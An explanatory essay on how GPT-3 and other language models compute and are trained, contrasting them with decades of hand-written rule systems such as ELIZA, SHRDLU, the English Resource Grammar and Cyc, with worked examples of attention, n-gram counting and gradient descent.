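# Why language models can write English when nobody can write the equivalent program by hand

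## What GPT-3 computes, and what writing it as ordinary code would mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. It reads the text so far, gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next, adds one of them and repeats. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020, is one of these programs, and the original ChatGPT was developed from it. Engineers wrote a procedure that adjusted billions of numbers until GPT-3's predictions were good, without anyone writing down the rules of English. GPT-3 uses those numbers to calculate the probabilities.

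In December 2022 Neel Nanda, who researches what goes on inside neural networks, wrote in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that programs like GPT-3 can more or less speak English at a human level, but "we have no idea how to write these ...". He said this offended him, and that solving the problem would be a profound scientific accomplishment. His view of the field has since shifted, and in 2024 he marked the post as out of date. His complaint is hard to state precisely because "human level" and "normal code" can each mean several things.

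### How good the English is

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3 as a neural network with 96 layers and 175 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. OpenAI set these weights, also called parameters, by training the network on about 300 billion tokens of text, mostly web pages, with some books and the English Wikipedia. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one.

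Much of the early evidence that language models could write human-level English came from a test by Brown and colleagues, who gave American readers news articles of about 200 words and asked which were written by journalists and which by GPT-3. Readers were right 52% of the time, and random guessing would get 50%. Readers got 86% on articles from a deliberately bad model, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the low score. With articles of about 500 words, readers still got 52% against GPT-3.

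This result is real, but it applies to little beyond news prose of a few hundred words. Brown and colleagues report that in longer passages GPT-3 repeated itself, lost coherence, contradicted itself and included sentences that did not follow. It also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and did little better than chance on one test of whether one sentence implies another. So GPT-3 in 2020 was fluent but limited. Its grammar and idiom were right, and it usually wrote the sort of thing that should come next.

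Later models have closed much of that gap. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested models with the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. After five-minute conversations, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on hand-written rules, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, 21% of the time with no persona.

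GPT-4o's English is far better than ELIZA's, so the last two figures would be very strange if the test measured command of English. Interrogators seem to have judged something closer to whether their partner behaved like an ordinary person. Jones and Bergen found that one of the more reliable signs that a partner was human was ignorance of something any AI should know, so a machine that passes has to hide part of what it can do. The result shows that the machine's English no longer gives it away, but not how good that English is.

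In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in typed conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. The AI systems replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the estimated difference between it and debaters who had since been coached was 0.0 points.

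The draw matters more here than the win, because it means that at equal length and speed the machines argued about as persuasively in writing as some of the best debaters in the world. These were short text conversations, typically about 15 minutes long, so they don't show how well a model would write a novel. But Nanda's term "human level", though generous to GPT-3, fairly describes its successors.

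### One sentence through the network

GPT-3 is a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, Lee and Trott follow the unfinished sentence "John wants his bank to cash the" through a simplified transformer. The same example works with GPT-3's real dimensions.

The program first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. The integers are arbitrary labels, and Karpathy remarks in *microgpt*, a guide to a GPT stripped to its essentials, that they might as well be emoji. The program uses each integer to look up a row in a large table of weights. In GPT-3, each row holds 12,288 numbers. The program then adds a row from a second table, chosen by the token's position in the text. If each word counts as one token, the unfinished sentence is now seven lists of 12,288 numbers. Researchers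 call the running list at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it.

Each of the 96 layers then does two things, starting with attention, which is the only step that moves information from one position to another. A layer of GPT-3 contains 96 attention heads that work side by side. At every position, each head multiplies the running list by matrices of weights to get three shorter lists of 128 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update the word "his", a head takes the query at "his" and compares it with the key at each position up to that point. The comparison is a dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The head then converts these scores into shares that sum to one:

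share of position s = exp(q · k_s / √128) / Σ_u exp(q · k_u / √128)

Here q is the query at "his", k_s is the key at position s, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the positions the head can use. The head outputs the sum of the values at those positions, each multiplied by its share.

For example, suppose the scores after the division by √128 are 4 for "John", 1 for "wants" and 0 for "his" itself. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "John" gets about 94% of the weight. Nearly everything this head adds at "his" then comes from "John", and later layers can use the link between the pronoun and the man. If GPT-3 has such a head, it's because training produced matrices that give useful matches of this kind, not because an engineer assigned a head to pronouns.

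In a GPT, attention lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. Lee and Trott's illustration, in which the network marks "bank" as a financial institution, is fine as a sketch, but "cash" comes later and so can't affect what the network computes at "bank". If the network uses "cash" to settle which sort of bank this is, it has to do so at "cash" or at "the", which follows it. A person writing the program by hand would probably go back and correct the entry for "bank".

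The second half of each layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. It expands the 12,288 numbers to 49,152, passes each of those through a simple function that reduces most negative values to nearly zero, and shrinks the result back to 12,288. The 49,152 intermediate units are the layer's neurons. The MLP layers contain most of GPT-3's weights, with 1.2 billion in each and 116 billion altogether by Lee and Trott's count. The attention matrices contain about 58 billion more, and the token and position tables contain most of the small remainder.

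MLP layers can supply facts that are not in the text. Lee and Trott describe an experiment in which researchers at Brown University asked GPT-2, the smaller predecessor of GPT-3, for the capital of Poland and read off its best guess after each of its 24 layers. For a few layers the best guess was "Poland". At layer 20 it became "Warsaw", because the MLP layer there added a particular list of numbers. Adding the same numbers to the list for China produced "Beijing".

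After GPT-3's last layer, the program takes the list at the final position, the one for "the", and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. One would expect "check" to come out high here and "river" low. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and goes through all 96 layers again for the next one. The probability of a longer text is the product of the steps, as Douglas (2023), in *Large Language Models*, explains. For the first three words about John, with the upright bar read as "given", the product is:

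P(John wants his) = P(John) × P(wants | John) × P(his | John wants)

GPT-3 is a function that takes a text of up to 2,048 tokens and returns a list of probabilities for the next token. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of test sentences, Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5, meaning the next word was on average about as hard for GPT-3 to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely words. The previous best for a model with no training on that collection was 35.8.

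Every step of this is arithmetic that a person could in principle do on paper, but the arithmetic comes with no account of what the numbers stand for. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to supply one by using a trained network's weights, and the numbers it produces along the way, to work out which algorithms the network runs. Its basic unit is the feature, a property of the text that the network represents internally, such as "inside a quotation". A circuit is a small set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one behaviour.

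The best-known example of a circuit completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A team at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, identified attention heads in GPT-2 that detect the repeated "John" and copy "Mary" to the end. Lee and Trott point out that the team's 25-page paper did not explain how GPT-2 determines that a person's name should come next. In a similar sentence about a restaurant, the natural next words might be "the valet".

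### Three things people call the program

Some of the puzzle comes from the word "program", which people use for the code that trains a model, the code that runs it, and the weights.

The training code is short. *nanoGPT*, another of Karpathy's projects, has a training loop of about 300 lines and a model definition of about the same length. It reproduces a small version of GPT-2 in roughly four days on a machine with eight graphics processors. A complete chat system is longer, but one person can still read it. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes one of around 8,000 lines, including the training code and a web interface.

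The code that runs a finished model is shorter still. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) is a tutorial in which the reader writes 60 lines of Python, loads the GPT-2 weights that OpenAI released, and generates text. *GPT-2 in One Function* puts the whole calculation into a single function of about 70 lines. Its two main inputs are the text and an object named "params", which holds the weights. All the information about verbs, plurals and Poland comes from those weights, and none of it is in the 70 lines.

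Karpathy's 200-line miniature shows how much depends on the weights. The program covers both training and running, and follows the design of GPT-2 with small simplifications. It has 4,192 weights and trains on a list of 32,000 first names. At the start the weights are random, and the program does no better than guessing among its 27 symbols. After a thousand rounds of training it produces fairly plausible names, such as "karia", "lenne" and "alerin". Training changes only the weights, not the code, and Karpathy calls the weights "the knowledge of the model".

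People wrote and understand the code that trains and runs the model, but the model's ability to write English is in its weights, which nobody wrote. Douglas can therefore call it amazing that a model "defined by a few short equations" does what it does, and add that nobody really understands how it works. The equations define the code that runs the model, and they would be the same for a model that had learned nothing.

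### What would count as writing it

With the weights singled out, "write it as code" still has at least three readings.

On the most literal reading, writing GPT-3 as ordinary code means pasting its weights into the running code as constants. The result is a valid program in an ordinary language that does exactly what the model does. At ten characters per weight, the file would be about 1.75 trillion characters long, but writing it would need no new idea. The tutorials do essentially the same thing for GPT-2, with the numbers in a separate file. Nanda can't have meant this kind of program, because his post describes a network as an inscrutable stack of matrices and recommends a software library he built for taking GPT-style models apart.

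In a more ambitious sense, writing GPT-3 as ordinary code would mean translating it exactly, replacing the matrices with logical conditions and branches that give the same output for every input. Such a translation exists because a computer stores numbers to limited precision and GPT-3 accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so there are finitely many inputs and one could in principle list them all with their answers. But the list would be far too long to write out. Karpathy's name generator reads at most 16 symbols from a set of 27, and a table of its full-length inputs alone would have about 8 × 10²² rows. For GPT-3, the number of rows has thousands of digits. Other exact translations may be much smaller, but exactness alone doesn't make them readable. For example, replacing each neuron with an if-statement could preserve the behaviour perfectly without explaining why "check" follows "cash the".

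For this puzzle, "ordinary code" means code that a person understands and could have written. Douglas describes this approach in discussing symbolic AI, the older tradition of designed systems. The designers work out a detailed understanding of the task and then encode it, so the meaning of the rules and the procedures that apply them is clear to them. A programmer can say what each part of such a program is for, and can usually predict the effect of changing it. An explicit program in this sense would have to produce English about as well as GPT-3, by steps that someone can follow, but it wouldn't have to reproduce GPT-3's numbers exactly.

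Douglas also mentions a hypothesis that makes this seem less hopeless, which is that language models solve problems with rules and algorithms much like those a designer would use, but training found them and stored them in the weights in a form nobody can yet read. If so, the explicit program already exists in some sense, and the job is to extract it. If the weights contain no such rules, there may be no program of readable length to find.

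The individual rules in an explicit program would be easy to write. For the sentence about John's bank, the program might contain a rule that raises the probability of "check" after "cash the", with a comment explaining that banks exchange checks for money. But GPT-3 also handles the sentences about the restaurant and the capital of Poland, along with an enormous number of sentences that no one has thought of yet, and nobody knows how to write the rules that would cover them all.

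## How far hand-written rules for English got

People have been trying to write rules for English by hand since at least the 1960s. The best programs built this way can now find a grammatical analysis for about 19 in 20 newspaper sentences, but none can write the articles themselves.

### From words to meaning and back

A rule-based language system usually begins with a dictionary. For the sentence "The bank cashed the check", the dictionary would list "bank" and "check" as words that can be nouns or verbs, and "cashed" as the past tense of a verb that takes an object. Grammar rules then state how words combine into phrases. If the arrow means "can consist of", three rules are enough here:

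sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase

noun phrase → "the" + noun

verb phrase → verb + noun phrase

A parser is a program that searches for ways to apply grammar rules to a string of words. In "The bank cashed the check", it can join "the" to "bank" only if "bank" is a noun, so it discards the verb reading. It builds "the check" in the same way, adds "cashed" to get a verb phrase, and joins that to "the bank" to form a sentence. If no combination of rules covers all the words, the parser returns nothing.

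Most systems then turn the result into a meaning representation, a formula in some kind of logic. Here it might be cash(bank, check), with a note that the event is in the past. Other programs can compare the formula with a database or draw conclusions from it. Generation runs the process backwards, so the rules could turn the same formula into "The bank cashed the check" or "The check was cashed by the bank". But the generator needs a meaning to start from, and the grammar doesn't supply one.

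### ELIZA and SHRDLU

ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that Jones and Bergen used as a baseline, uses almost none of this. It looks for keywords in the user's sentence. A keyword triggers decomposition rules, which cut the sentence into pieces, and a reassembly rule builds the reply from those pieces (Weizenbaum, 1966).

One of ELIZA's rules matches any sentence with "you" somewhere before "me" and puts the words between them into the frame "What makes you think I ... you?" It turns "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", which sounds attentive. But it would also turn "Thank you for listening to me" into "What makes you think I for listening to you?" A programmer could add a special rule for thanks, then another for the next sentence that goes wrong, but the repairs would never end because ELIZA contains nothing about what hating or listening is.

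Around 1970, Terry Winograd, also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went to the other extreme with SHRDLU, a program that completely understood a very small world. *SHRDLU the Robot* describes that world as a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured toy blocks. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd started from the belief that a computer can't handle language reasonably unless it understands the subject being discussed. SHRDLU therefore combined a full grammatical analysis of each sentence with information about the blocks and the conversation so far.

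When Winograd typed "Grasp the pyramid" and the table held several pyramids, SHRDLU replied that it didn't understand which one he meant. "The pyramid" implies a single object, but the program had searched the scene and found several. When he asked it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box, SHRDLU worked out that "it" meant the taller block. Interpreting these sentences took far more than keyword matching, and a person could follow every step.

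SHRDLU worked because Winograd could write down everything that was true of its table and blocks. It can't process a sentence about John's bank, and adding "bank" to its dictionary would hardly help. The program would also need a description of money as complete as its description of the table and blocks, and nobody can list everything that is true of money.

### Thirty years on one grammar

The English Resource Grammar (ERG) is the best test of whether the early programs simply needed more grammar. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest available implementation of a formal grammar, measured by how much real text it covers. The work began at Stanford for a system that translated short spoken sentences, as Flickinger, its main developer, recalls in *Implementing a theory at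 scale* (2024). *The ERG at MRP 2019* (Oepen and Flickinger, 2019) estimates that the grammar and its companion collection of analysed sentences had taken more than thirty person-years since 1993.

Most of the information in the English Resource Grammar (ERG) is in its dictionary. Each entry belongs to a type that specifies what the word can combine with. "Law", for example, has one entry for its ordinary use and another for when a clause follows, as in "a law that ...". The 2025 release has 44,366 dictionary entries, sorted into 1,398 types, along with 298 types of syntactic construction and 100 rules for word forms. This is tiny compared with GPT-3's 175 billion weights, and every item in the ERG has a name and a purpose.

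The grammar did badly when it was first tested on unrestricted text. In *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, Baldwin, Bender and colleagues tested the July 2003 version, which had about 10,500 dictionary entries and 77 rules for building phrases, on 20,000 strings of written British English. The grammar could handle every word in only 32% of the strings. The parser found an analysis for 57% of those, and at least one analysis was correct for 83% of the strings it parsed. Overall, about 15% of the original sample received a correct analysis.

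Baldwin and colleagues found that missing dictionary information caused 40% of the parsing failures, often because the dictionary listed only one use of a word, such as "table" as a noun but not as a verb. Missing constructions caused another 39%. The researchers thought the dictionary gaps would be easier to fill, since most new words fit an existing type, while a new construction needs an analysis compatible with the rest of the grammar.

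Fifteen more years of work closed much of the gap. Flickinger (2018), in *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution*, reports that the 2014 version of the grammar produced at least one analysis for 92% of sentences in a set of Wikipedia articles, and an annotator confirmed a correct analysis for 80%. The 2018 version raised the confirmed share to 89%, although a better annotation tool may explain part of the gain.

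Some of this progress came from general rules, but much of it came one construction at a time. The release notes for the *English Resource Grammar*, maintained by the international group DELPH-IN, show that in 2011 the developers added coverage of constructions such as "too tall a building" and "Were we to visit Paris, we would be happy". In 2013 a Sherlock Holmes text led them to add a rule for "He arrived a hero and departed a villain". Flickinger and Bond (2003) had already concluded that a grammar with broad coverage will necessarily contain both very general and very idiosyncratic rules. There is no obvious limit to how many idiosyncratic rules English needs.

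In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) ran the ERG on opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* and on paragraphs that language models wrote for the same headlines. The parser found an analysis for 94.8% of the journalists' sentences from 2025 and 98.5% of GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o's were longer on average. The researchers attribute the higher figure to the regularity of the model's prose. They didn't check whether each analysis was correct, and they tested only news.

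Even so, the ERG, a hand-written grammar, can describe the structure of nearly everything GPT-4o produced in this test. Nobody has managed to hand-write rules for choosing one of those sentences over the others the grammar allows. For example, the ERG accepts both "check" and "river" after "The bank cashed the".

### Where to attach a phrase

The same difficulty arises in reading a sentence, because a broad grammar usually produces too many analyses. The 2003 version of the ERG produced an average of 64 analyses for strings of 10 to 20 words. In a separate experiment with tourism brochures, the average was 187 for strings averaging 13 words. Oepen and Flickinger describe single sentences with hundreds or thousands of analyses.

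Kenneth Church and Ramesh Patil showed in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982) how quickly one common kind of ambiguity grows. English lets a prepositional phrase, such as "in the park", attach to a noun or to a verb. "She watched the man in the park" therefore has two structures, one in which "in the park" describes the watching and one in which it describes the man.

Now add "with a telescope". If "in the park" belongs to "man", the new phrase can attach to "watched", "man" or "park", which gives three structures. If "in the park" belongs to "watched", the new phrase can attach only to "watched" or "park", because attachments can't cross and "man" is no longer available. That gives two more, for a total of five. A further phrase, such as "on the hill", raises the total to 14. For n prepositional phrases after the object, the number of structures is:

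(2n + 2)! / ((n + 1)! × (n + 2)!)

Here an exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number. Four phrases give 42 structures, and ten give 58,786. These counts, known as Catalan numbers, cover only this one kind of ambiguity. They leave out the ambiguity that arises because "park" and "man" can also be verbs.

Adding detail to a grammar does not rule out the wrong structures if its rules refer only to word classes. In "She saw the man in the park with a telescope", the telescope is probably what she was looking through. If the sentence ended "with a beard" or "with a fountain" instead, the beard would clearly belong to the man and the fountain to the park. All three phrases consist of "with", "a" and a singular noun, so a rule about word classes treats them alike. A reader tells them apart by knowing about men, parks and telescopes.

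Even then the answer is only likely, since the man might be carrying the telescope. Winograd made a similar point about pronouns with a pair of sentences about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit. In the first, the councillors refused because "they" feared violence, and in the second, because "they" advocated revolution. The grammar is the same, but most readers take "they" to mean the councillors in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second.

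The ERG's developers use a statistical model, rather than hand-written rules, to make these choices. Since around 2001, annotators have picked the intended analysis for each sentence in a growing collection, which held about 85,400 utterances by 2016. The model is trained on their choices and ranks the analyses that the grammar produces. So even the most thorough hand-written grammar of English relies on a trained model for choices that a reader would make using knowledge of the world.

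### Writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat also tried to write down that knowledge, starting Cyc in 1984 to enter by hand the common facts that people leave unstated. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gave two reasons for the project. Large programs were brittle, breaking on problems their builders hadn't foreseen, and they took too much labour to build. With a shared stock of common sense, later programs wouldn't have to start from nothing.

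About a decade into the Cyc project, Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported a person-century of effort, about 100,000 general concepts and about a million axioms entered by hand. One axiom was that you have to be awake to eat. *Douglas B. Lenat*, a 2023 obituary, gives a final total of more than 2,000 person-years and more than 25 million rules, including one that you hold a coffee cup with the open end up. Liu's *Cyc*, a very critical history of the project, gives 30 million rules and a cost of 200 million dollars. These later totals are hard to check because Cycorp, the company that took over the project, kept much of its work private.

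Lenat's figures for 1995 come to about 10,000 axioms per person-year, and the obituary's come to about 12,500 rules. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. If that had happened, the number of rules per person-year should have risen steeply, but on these figures it rose by only about a quarter. The comparison isn't exact, since a rule in 2023 may not be the same sort of thing as an axiom in 1995, but it suggests that Cyc had not begun learning this way.

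Cyc found some customers. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) describes a company of 54 employees besides Lenat that sold services mainly to pay for the knowledge base. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception elsewhere as lukewarm and suggests that the closed system may have been part of the reason. Liu is harsher, concluding that after 40 years there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc.

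Lenat built Cyc mainly to reason, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed attempt at GPT-3. Still, it shows how much a hand-written English program might be missing. To resolve the ambiguity in the sentence about the telescope, a program needs facts about telescopes. It also needs some measure of how often people look through them and how often they just carry them, because an axiom that people can carry telescopes doesn't show which reading is more likely.

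### What speakers know but can't state

Besides the problem of world knowledge, parts of the grammar are hard to write down. Baldwin and colleagues note that one can say "Kim arrived Tuesday" but not "Kim arrived afternoon". One can also have "an interest in photography" but not "an interest of photography". These facts belong to particular words or small groups of words, so grammar writers have to record each one in the dictionary.

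Adding a rule to cover exceptions can also make a grammar accept bad English. English compounds usually have a singular noun in front, as in "flower garden", but "systems analyst" and "weapons production" are normal. The 2014 version of the ERG had no general rule for plural nouns in this position, so its dictionary listed common cases such as "systems". The 2018 version has such a rule, and 1,055 sentences in Flickinger's collection use it. Flickinger notes that, as a result, the grammar now also wrongly accepts "flowers garden" and "towels rack".

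No obvious setting of the rule would be right, because the rule either applies or doesn't, while speakers find some such compounds natural, some a little odd and some very odd. A new rule can also create new readings of sentences that the old grammar handled well, so after each major revision annotators have to recheck some of the sentences they had already settled. As the grammar grows, a new rule can do harm in more places.

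A programmer can't get the rules of English just by asking speakers which ones they follow, because "we can know more than we can tell", as Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. Similarly, any fluent speaker hears that "Kim arrived afternoon" is wrong, but very few could state the rule, so linguists have to reconstruct it by trying out examples.

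The economist David Autor applied this to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He argued that computers took over bookkeeping and repetitive factory work early because programmers could state the steps. They made much less progress with tasks that call for judgement or common sense, including many that people find easy. Autor thought engineers could get around the problem either by simplifying the surroundings until explicit rules are good enough, as Winograd did with his table of blocks, or by having a machine infer the rules from examples.

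Polanyi's observation that we know more than we can tell explains why writing the rules is slow, but it doesn't prove that it's impossible. In 1993, nobody could have recited the rules now in the English Resource Grammar (ERG), and linguists have since made much of that tacit knowledge explicit. How far this can go is an open question. After thirty years, the ERG covers most of the grammar of edited English but very little of what makes one sentence a sensible continuation of another.

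### What the rules are good for

The hand-written systems have advantages that GPT-3 lacks. When the ERG accepts "flowers garden", Flickinger can name the rule responsible and decide whether to keep it. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue that reasoning systems like Cyc have similar advantages, because they can show every step of a long argument and a person can check where each piece of knowledge came from. They propose combining such a system with language models, whose answers are plausible but not necessarily correct.

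Rules can also come with guarantees. The ERG always builds the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts by a fixed procedure, so a meaning representation can't contain a relation that didn't come from a word or rule. The guarantee covers only the procedure, so if a dictionary entry is wrong, the grammar will produce the wrong meaning.

These properties keep hand-written grammars in use. *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?* (2026) lists among their uses grammar checking, language teaching and, more recently, producing annotated examples to train other systems. Researchers also use them to measure grammatical patterns in text. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that, in their samples, journalists sometimes followed "law" with a clause, as in "There is a law that ...", and the language models never did. Counting words would have missed this difference, because the models also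 used "law".

But on at least one task, trained systems have nearly matched the ERG. Oepen and Flickinger compared it with parsers from a 2019 competition on producing two kinds of meaning representation that derive from the ERG. On one, the ERG scored 96.1 out of 100 and the best trained parser scored 95.5. On the other, the scores were 95.2 and 94.5. The trained parsers contained almost no hand-written linguistic knowledge, although they had learned from examples that people and the ERG had produced together. Oepen and Flickinger, who had spent decades on the grammar, said they were impressed.

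### Counting words instead

The turn from rules to statistics began with speech recognition. In the 1970s, a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek was building a program to turn recorded speech into text. Such a program often has to choose between word sequences that sound alike, such as "cash the check" and "cash the Czech". The recording alone isn't enough to determine which one the speaker said.

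Jelinek's group treated the choice as a problem in probability. For each candidate sequence of words, the program multiplied the probability of hearing this sound if the speaker said those words by the probability that anyone would say them. A model that supplies the second probability is a language model, and GPT-3 is one in this sense.

The group estimated that number by counting. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. With n = 3, the estimate for "check" after "cash the" is:

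P(check | cash the) = count("cash the check") / count("cash the")

Suppose "cash the" occurs 200 times in a collection of text, and "check" follows it 120 times. The estimated probability that "check" comes next is then 120/200, or 0.6. If "Czech" never follows "cash the", its estimate is zero, which is too low because someone may say it one day. Practical models therefore move a little probability from the sequences that occurred to those that didn't.

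People write about banks exchanging checks for money, so the counts reflect that fact even though no one programmed it in. The counts can also represent degrees, which the axioms and yes-or-no rules couldn't. Jelinek became famous for remarking that his speech recogniser improved whenever a linguist left the team, though the remark survives in several versions. The computer scientist Rich Sutton later called the broader pattern the "bitter lesson": general methods overtake hand-built knowledge as computers improve.

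An n-gram model is still readable in a way, since each entry in its table is the count of a particular phrase. Its weakness is that it predicts each word from only the few words before it. In "The checks that my brother left at the bank were", the verb has to agree with "checks", eight words back. A three-word model uses only "the bank", which is more often followed by "was", so it gets the verb wrong.

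Lengthening the window doesn't solve this. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences and about 3 × 10²¹ five-word sequences. Almost none of these appear in even the largest collection of text, so there is usually nothing to count. A model with a longer window needs a way to apply what it has learned from one sentence to similar ones.

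## How training finds a program that nobody wrote

A formula with adjustable numbers can estimate cases nobody has observed, which a table of counts can't. The Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* illustrates this with a cannonball dropped from the floors of a tower. If you time the fall from only some floors, a table of the results has no entry for the others. You can instead guess that a straight line, a + bx, will fit reasonably well, and choose a and b to bring the line as close as possible to the measured times. The line then gives an estimate for every floor.

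GPT-3 does the same sort of thing with 175 billion numbers, called weights, instead of two. A person could find good values for a and b by trial and error, but nobody could set 175 billion weights that way.

### One step of training

Training starts with a way to score a prediction. For GPT-3 the score is the loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61.

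If the vocabulary had only three words, "check", "river" and "valet", an untrained model might give each a score of 0 as the next word in the earlier example, "John wants his bank to cash the". The exponential formula turns these scores into probabilities of 1/3 each. The text continues with "check", so the loss is −ln(1/3) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

To improve the prediction, the training program needs to know how the loss changes with each score. Writing s for a score, the loss here is:

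loss = −s_check + ln(exp(s_check) + exp(s_river) + exp(s_valet))

The slope of the loss for a given score is how fast the loss rises as that score rises. Differentiating the formula gives a very simple answer:

slope = predicted probability − actual probability

The actual probability is 1 for "check", because that word came next, and 0 for the others. The slopes are therefore −0.67 for "check" and +0.33 for "river" and "valet". This list of slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every number a little against its slope. With a step of size 1, the scores become 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The probability of "check" rises to 0.58 and the loss falls to 0.55. A second step brings the probability to 0.72 and the loss to 0.33. The steps get smaller as the prediction improves, because each slope equals the error in that word's probability.

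If "check" follows these words six times in ten, training raises its score six times and lowers it four times, and the increases and decreases balance when the model gives it a probability of 0.6. An n-gram model gets the same answer by counting, but it stores a separate count for every phrase. A network uses the same weights for all phrases, so a correction made after "cash the check" also changes what it predicts after "deposit the".

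### Passing the correction back to the weights

In a real network, the training program can't adjust the scores directly, because the network calculates them from the weights. Backpropagation works out each weight's share of the correction.

Suppose the score for "check" includes the term w × h, where w is a weight of 0.3 and h is a number from an earlier layer. Suppose also that h = v × x, where v is a weight of 4 and x is 0.5, so h is 2. The slope for the score is −0.67, as before. Raising w by one unit would raise the score by 2, so the slope for w is −0.67 × 2, or about −1.33. Raising v by one unit would raise h by 0.5, which would raise the score by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the slope for v is −0.67 × 0.15, or about −0.10. Both weights should go up, and the loss is much more sensitive to w.

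Each slope is the product of the effects along the path from the weight to the loss. If a weight affects the loss along several paths, the program adds up their products. The program starts at the scores and works backwards through the layers, so it can reuse the results from each layer to calculate the slopes in the layer before it.

Reusing results makes training practical. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the prediction itself. So GPT-3's training program could get 175 billion slopes with about as much calculation as two more predictions. Without backpropagation, it would have to nudge each weight separately and predict again, which would take 175 billion predictions for a single step.

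In practice the program averages the slopes over many predictions before it changes the weights. Kaplan's team typically used about half a million tokens per step and took 250,000 steps. By their rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or around 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3.

### Scoring without knowing how

Training can find a program that nobody can write partly because gradient descent needs only a score for each prediction, and people can score a prediction without knowing how to make it. For text, scoring takes no skill because the training text already contains the next word. Nobody has to state the rule that allows "Kim arrived Tuesday" and forbids "Kim arrived afternoon". The first pattern appears in the training text and the second hardly ever does, so training adjusts the weights to make the first more probable.

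Gradient descent works only if the loss changes gradually as the weights change, because otherwise there is no slope to follow. A small adjustment can't make a yes-or-no grammar rule slightly more correct, so gradient descent can't tune one. It can tune a network, which consists of numbers that training can change by tiny amounts, but nobody designed those numbers to be readable.

People still choose the network's design, the loss, the training text and settings such as the step size. The design matters because attention lets the network use distant words, which an n-gram model can't do. But the details of a transformer's shape matter little. Kaplan and colleagues compared a network with 6 very wide layers with one that had 48 narrower layers, and the losses were within 3% of each other. If the designers had been putting English into the network through its shape, a change that large should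 have changed the loss more.

The choice of text is a bigger contribution, because everything specific to English came from the text. The same researchers trained their model on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. Thousands of people thus helped select the examples without writing any rules.

### What a predictor has to pick up

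Next-token prediction sounds too trivial to teach anyone much, but many different kinds of knowledge lower the loss.

In the sentence "The letters in the drawer were addressed to her," a model that doesn't identify whether "letters" or "drawer" is the subject might give "was" and "were" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69 on "were". A model that gets the grammar right could give "were" a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01.

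Storing facts can lower a model's loss. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a model that predicts only that a city comes next, spreading its probability evenly over 100 cities, has a loss of 4.61 at "Warsaw". A model with the fact in its weights has a loss near zero.

A model that used only grammar and facts about the world could predict that the last number in "Anna had seven eggs, broke two and baked with three, so she had two left" is small, but not which small number it is. If it gave ten numbers equal probability, its loss on that word would be 2.30, and learning to subtract would remove nearly all of it. Memorising the sentence would also reduce the loss, but English text contains far more sums than a model could memorise, so a general method lowers the loss on more of them.

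These rewards are very unequal. If one token in 100,000 depended on subtraction like this, learning it perfectly would reduce the average loss by only 0.00002. Subject-verb agreement comes up constantly, so the model should learn it much earlier.

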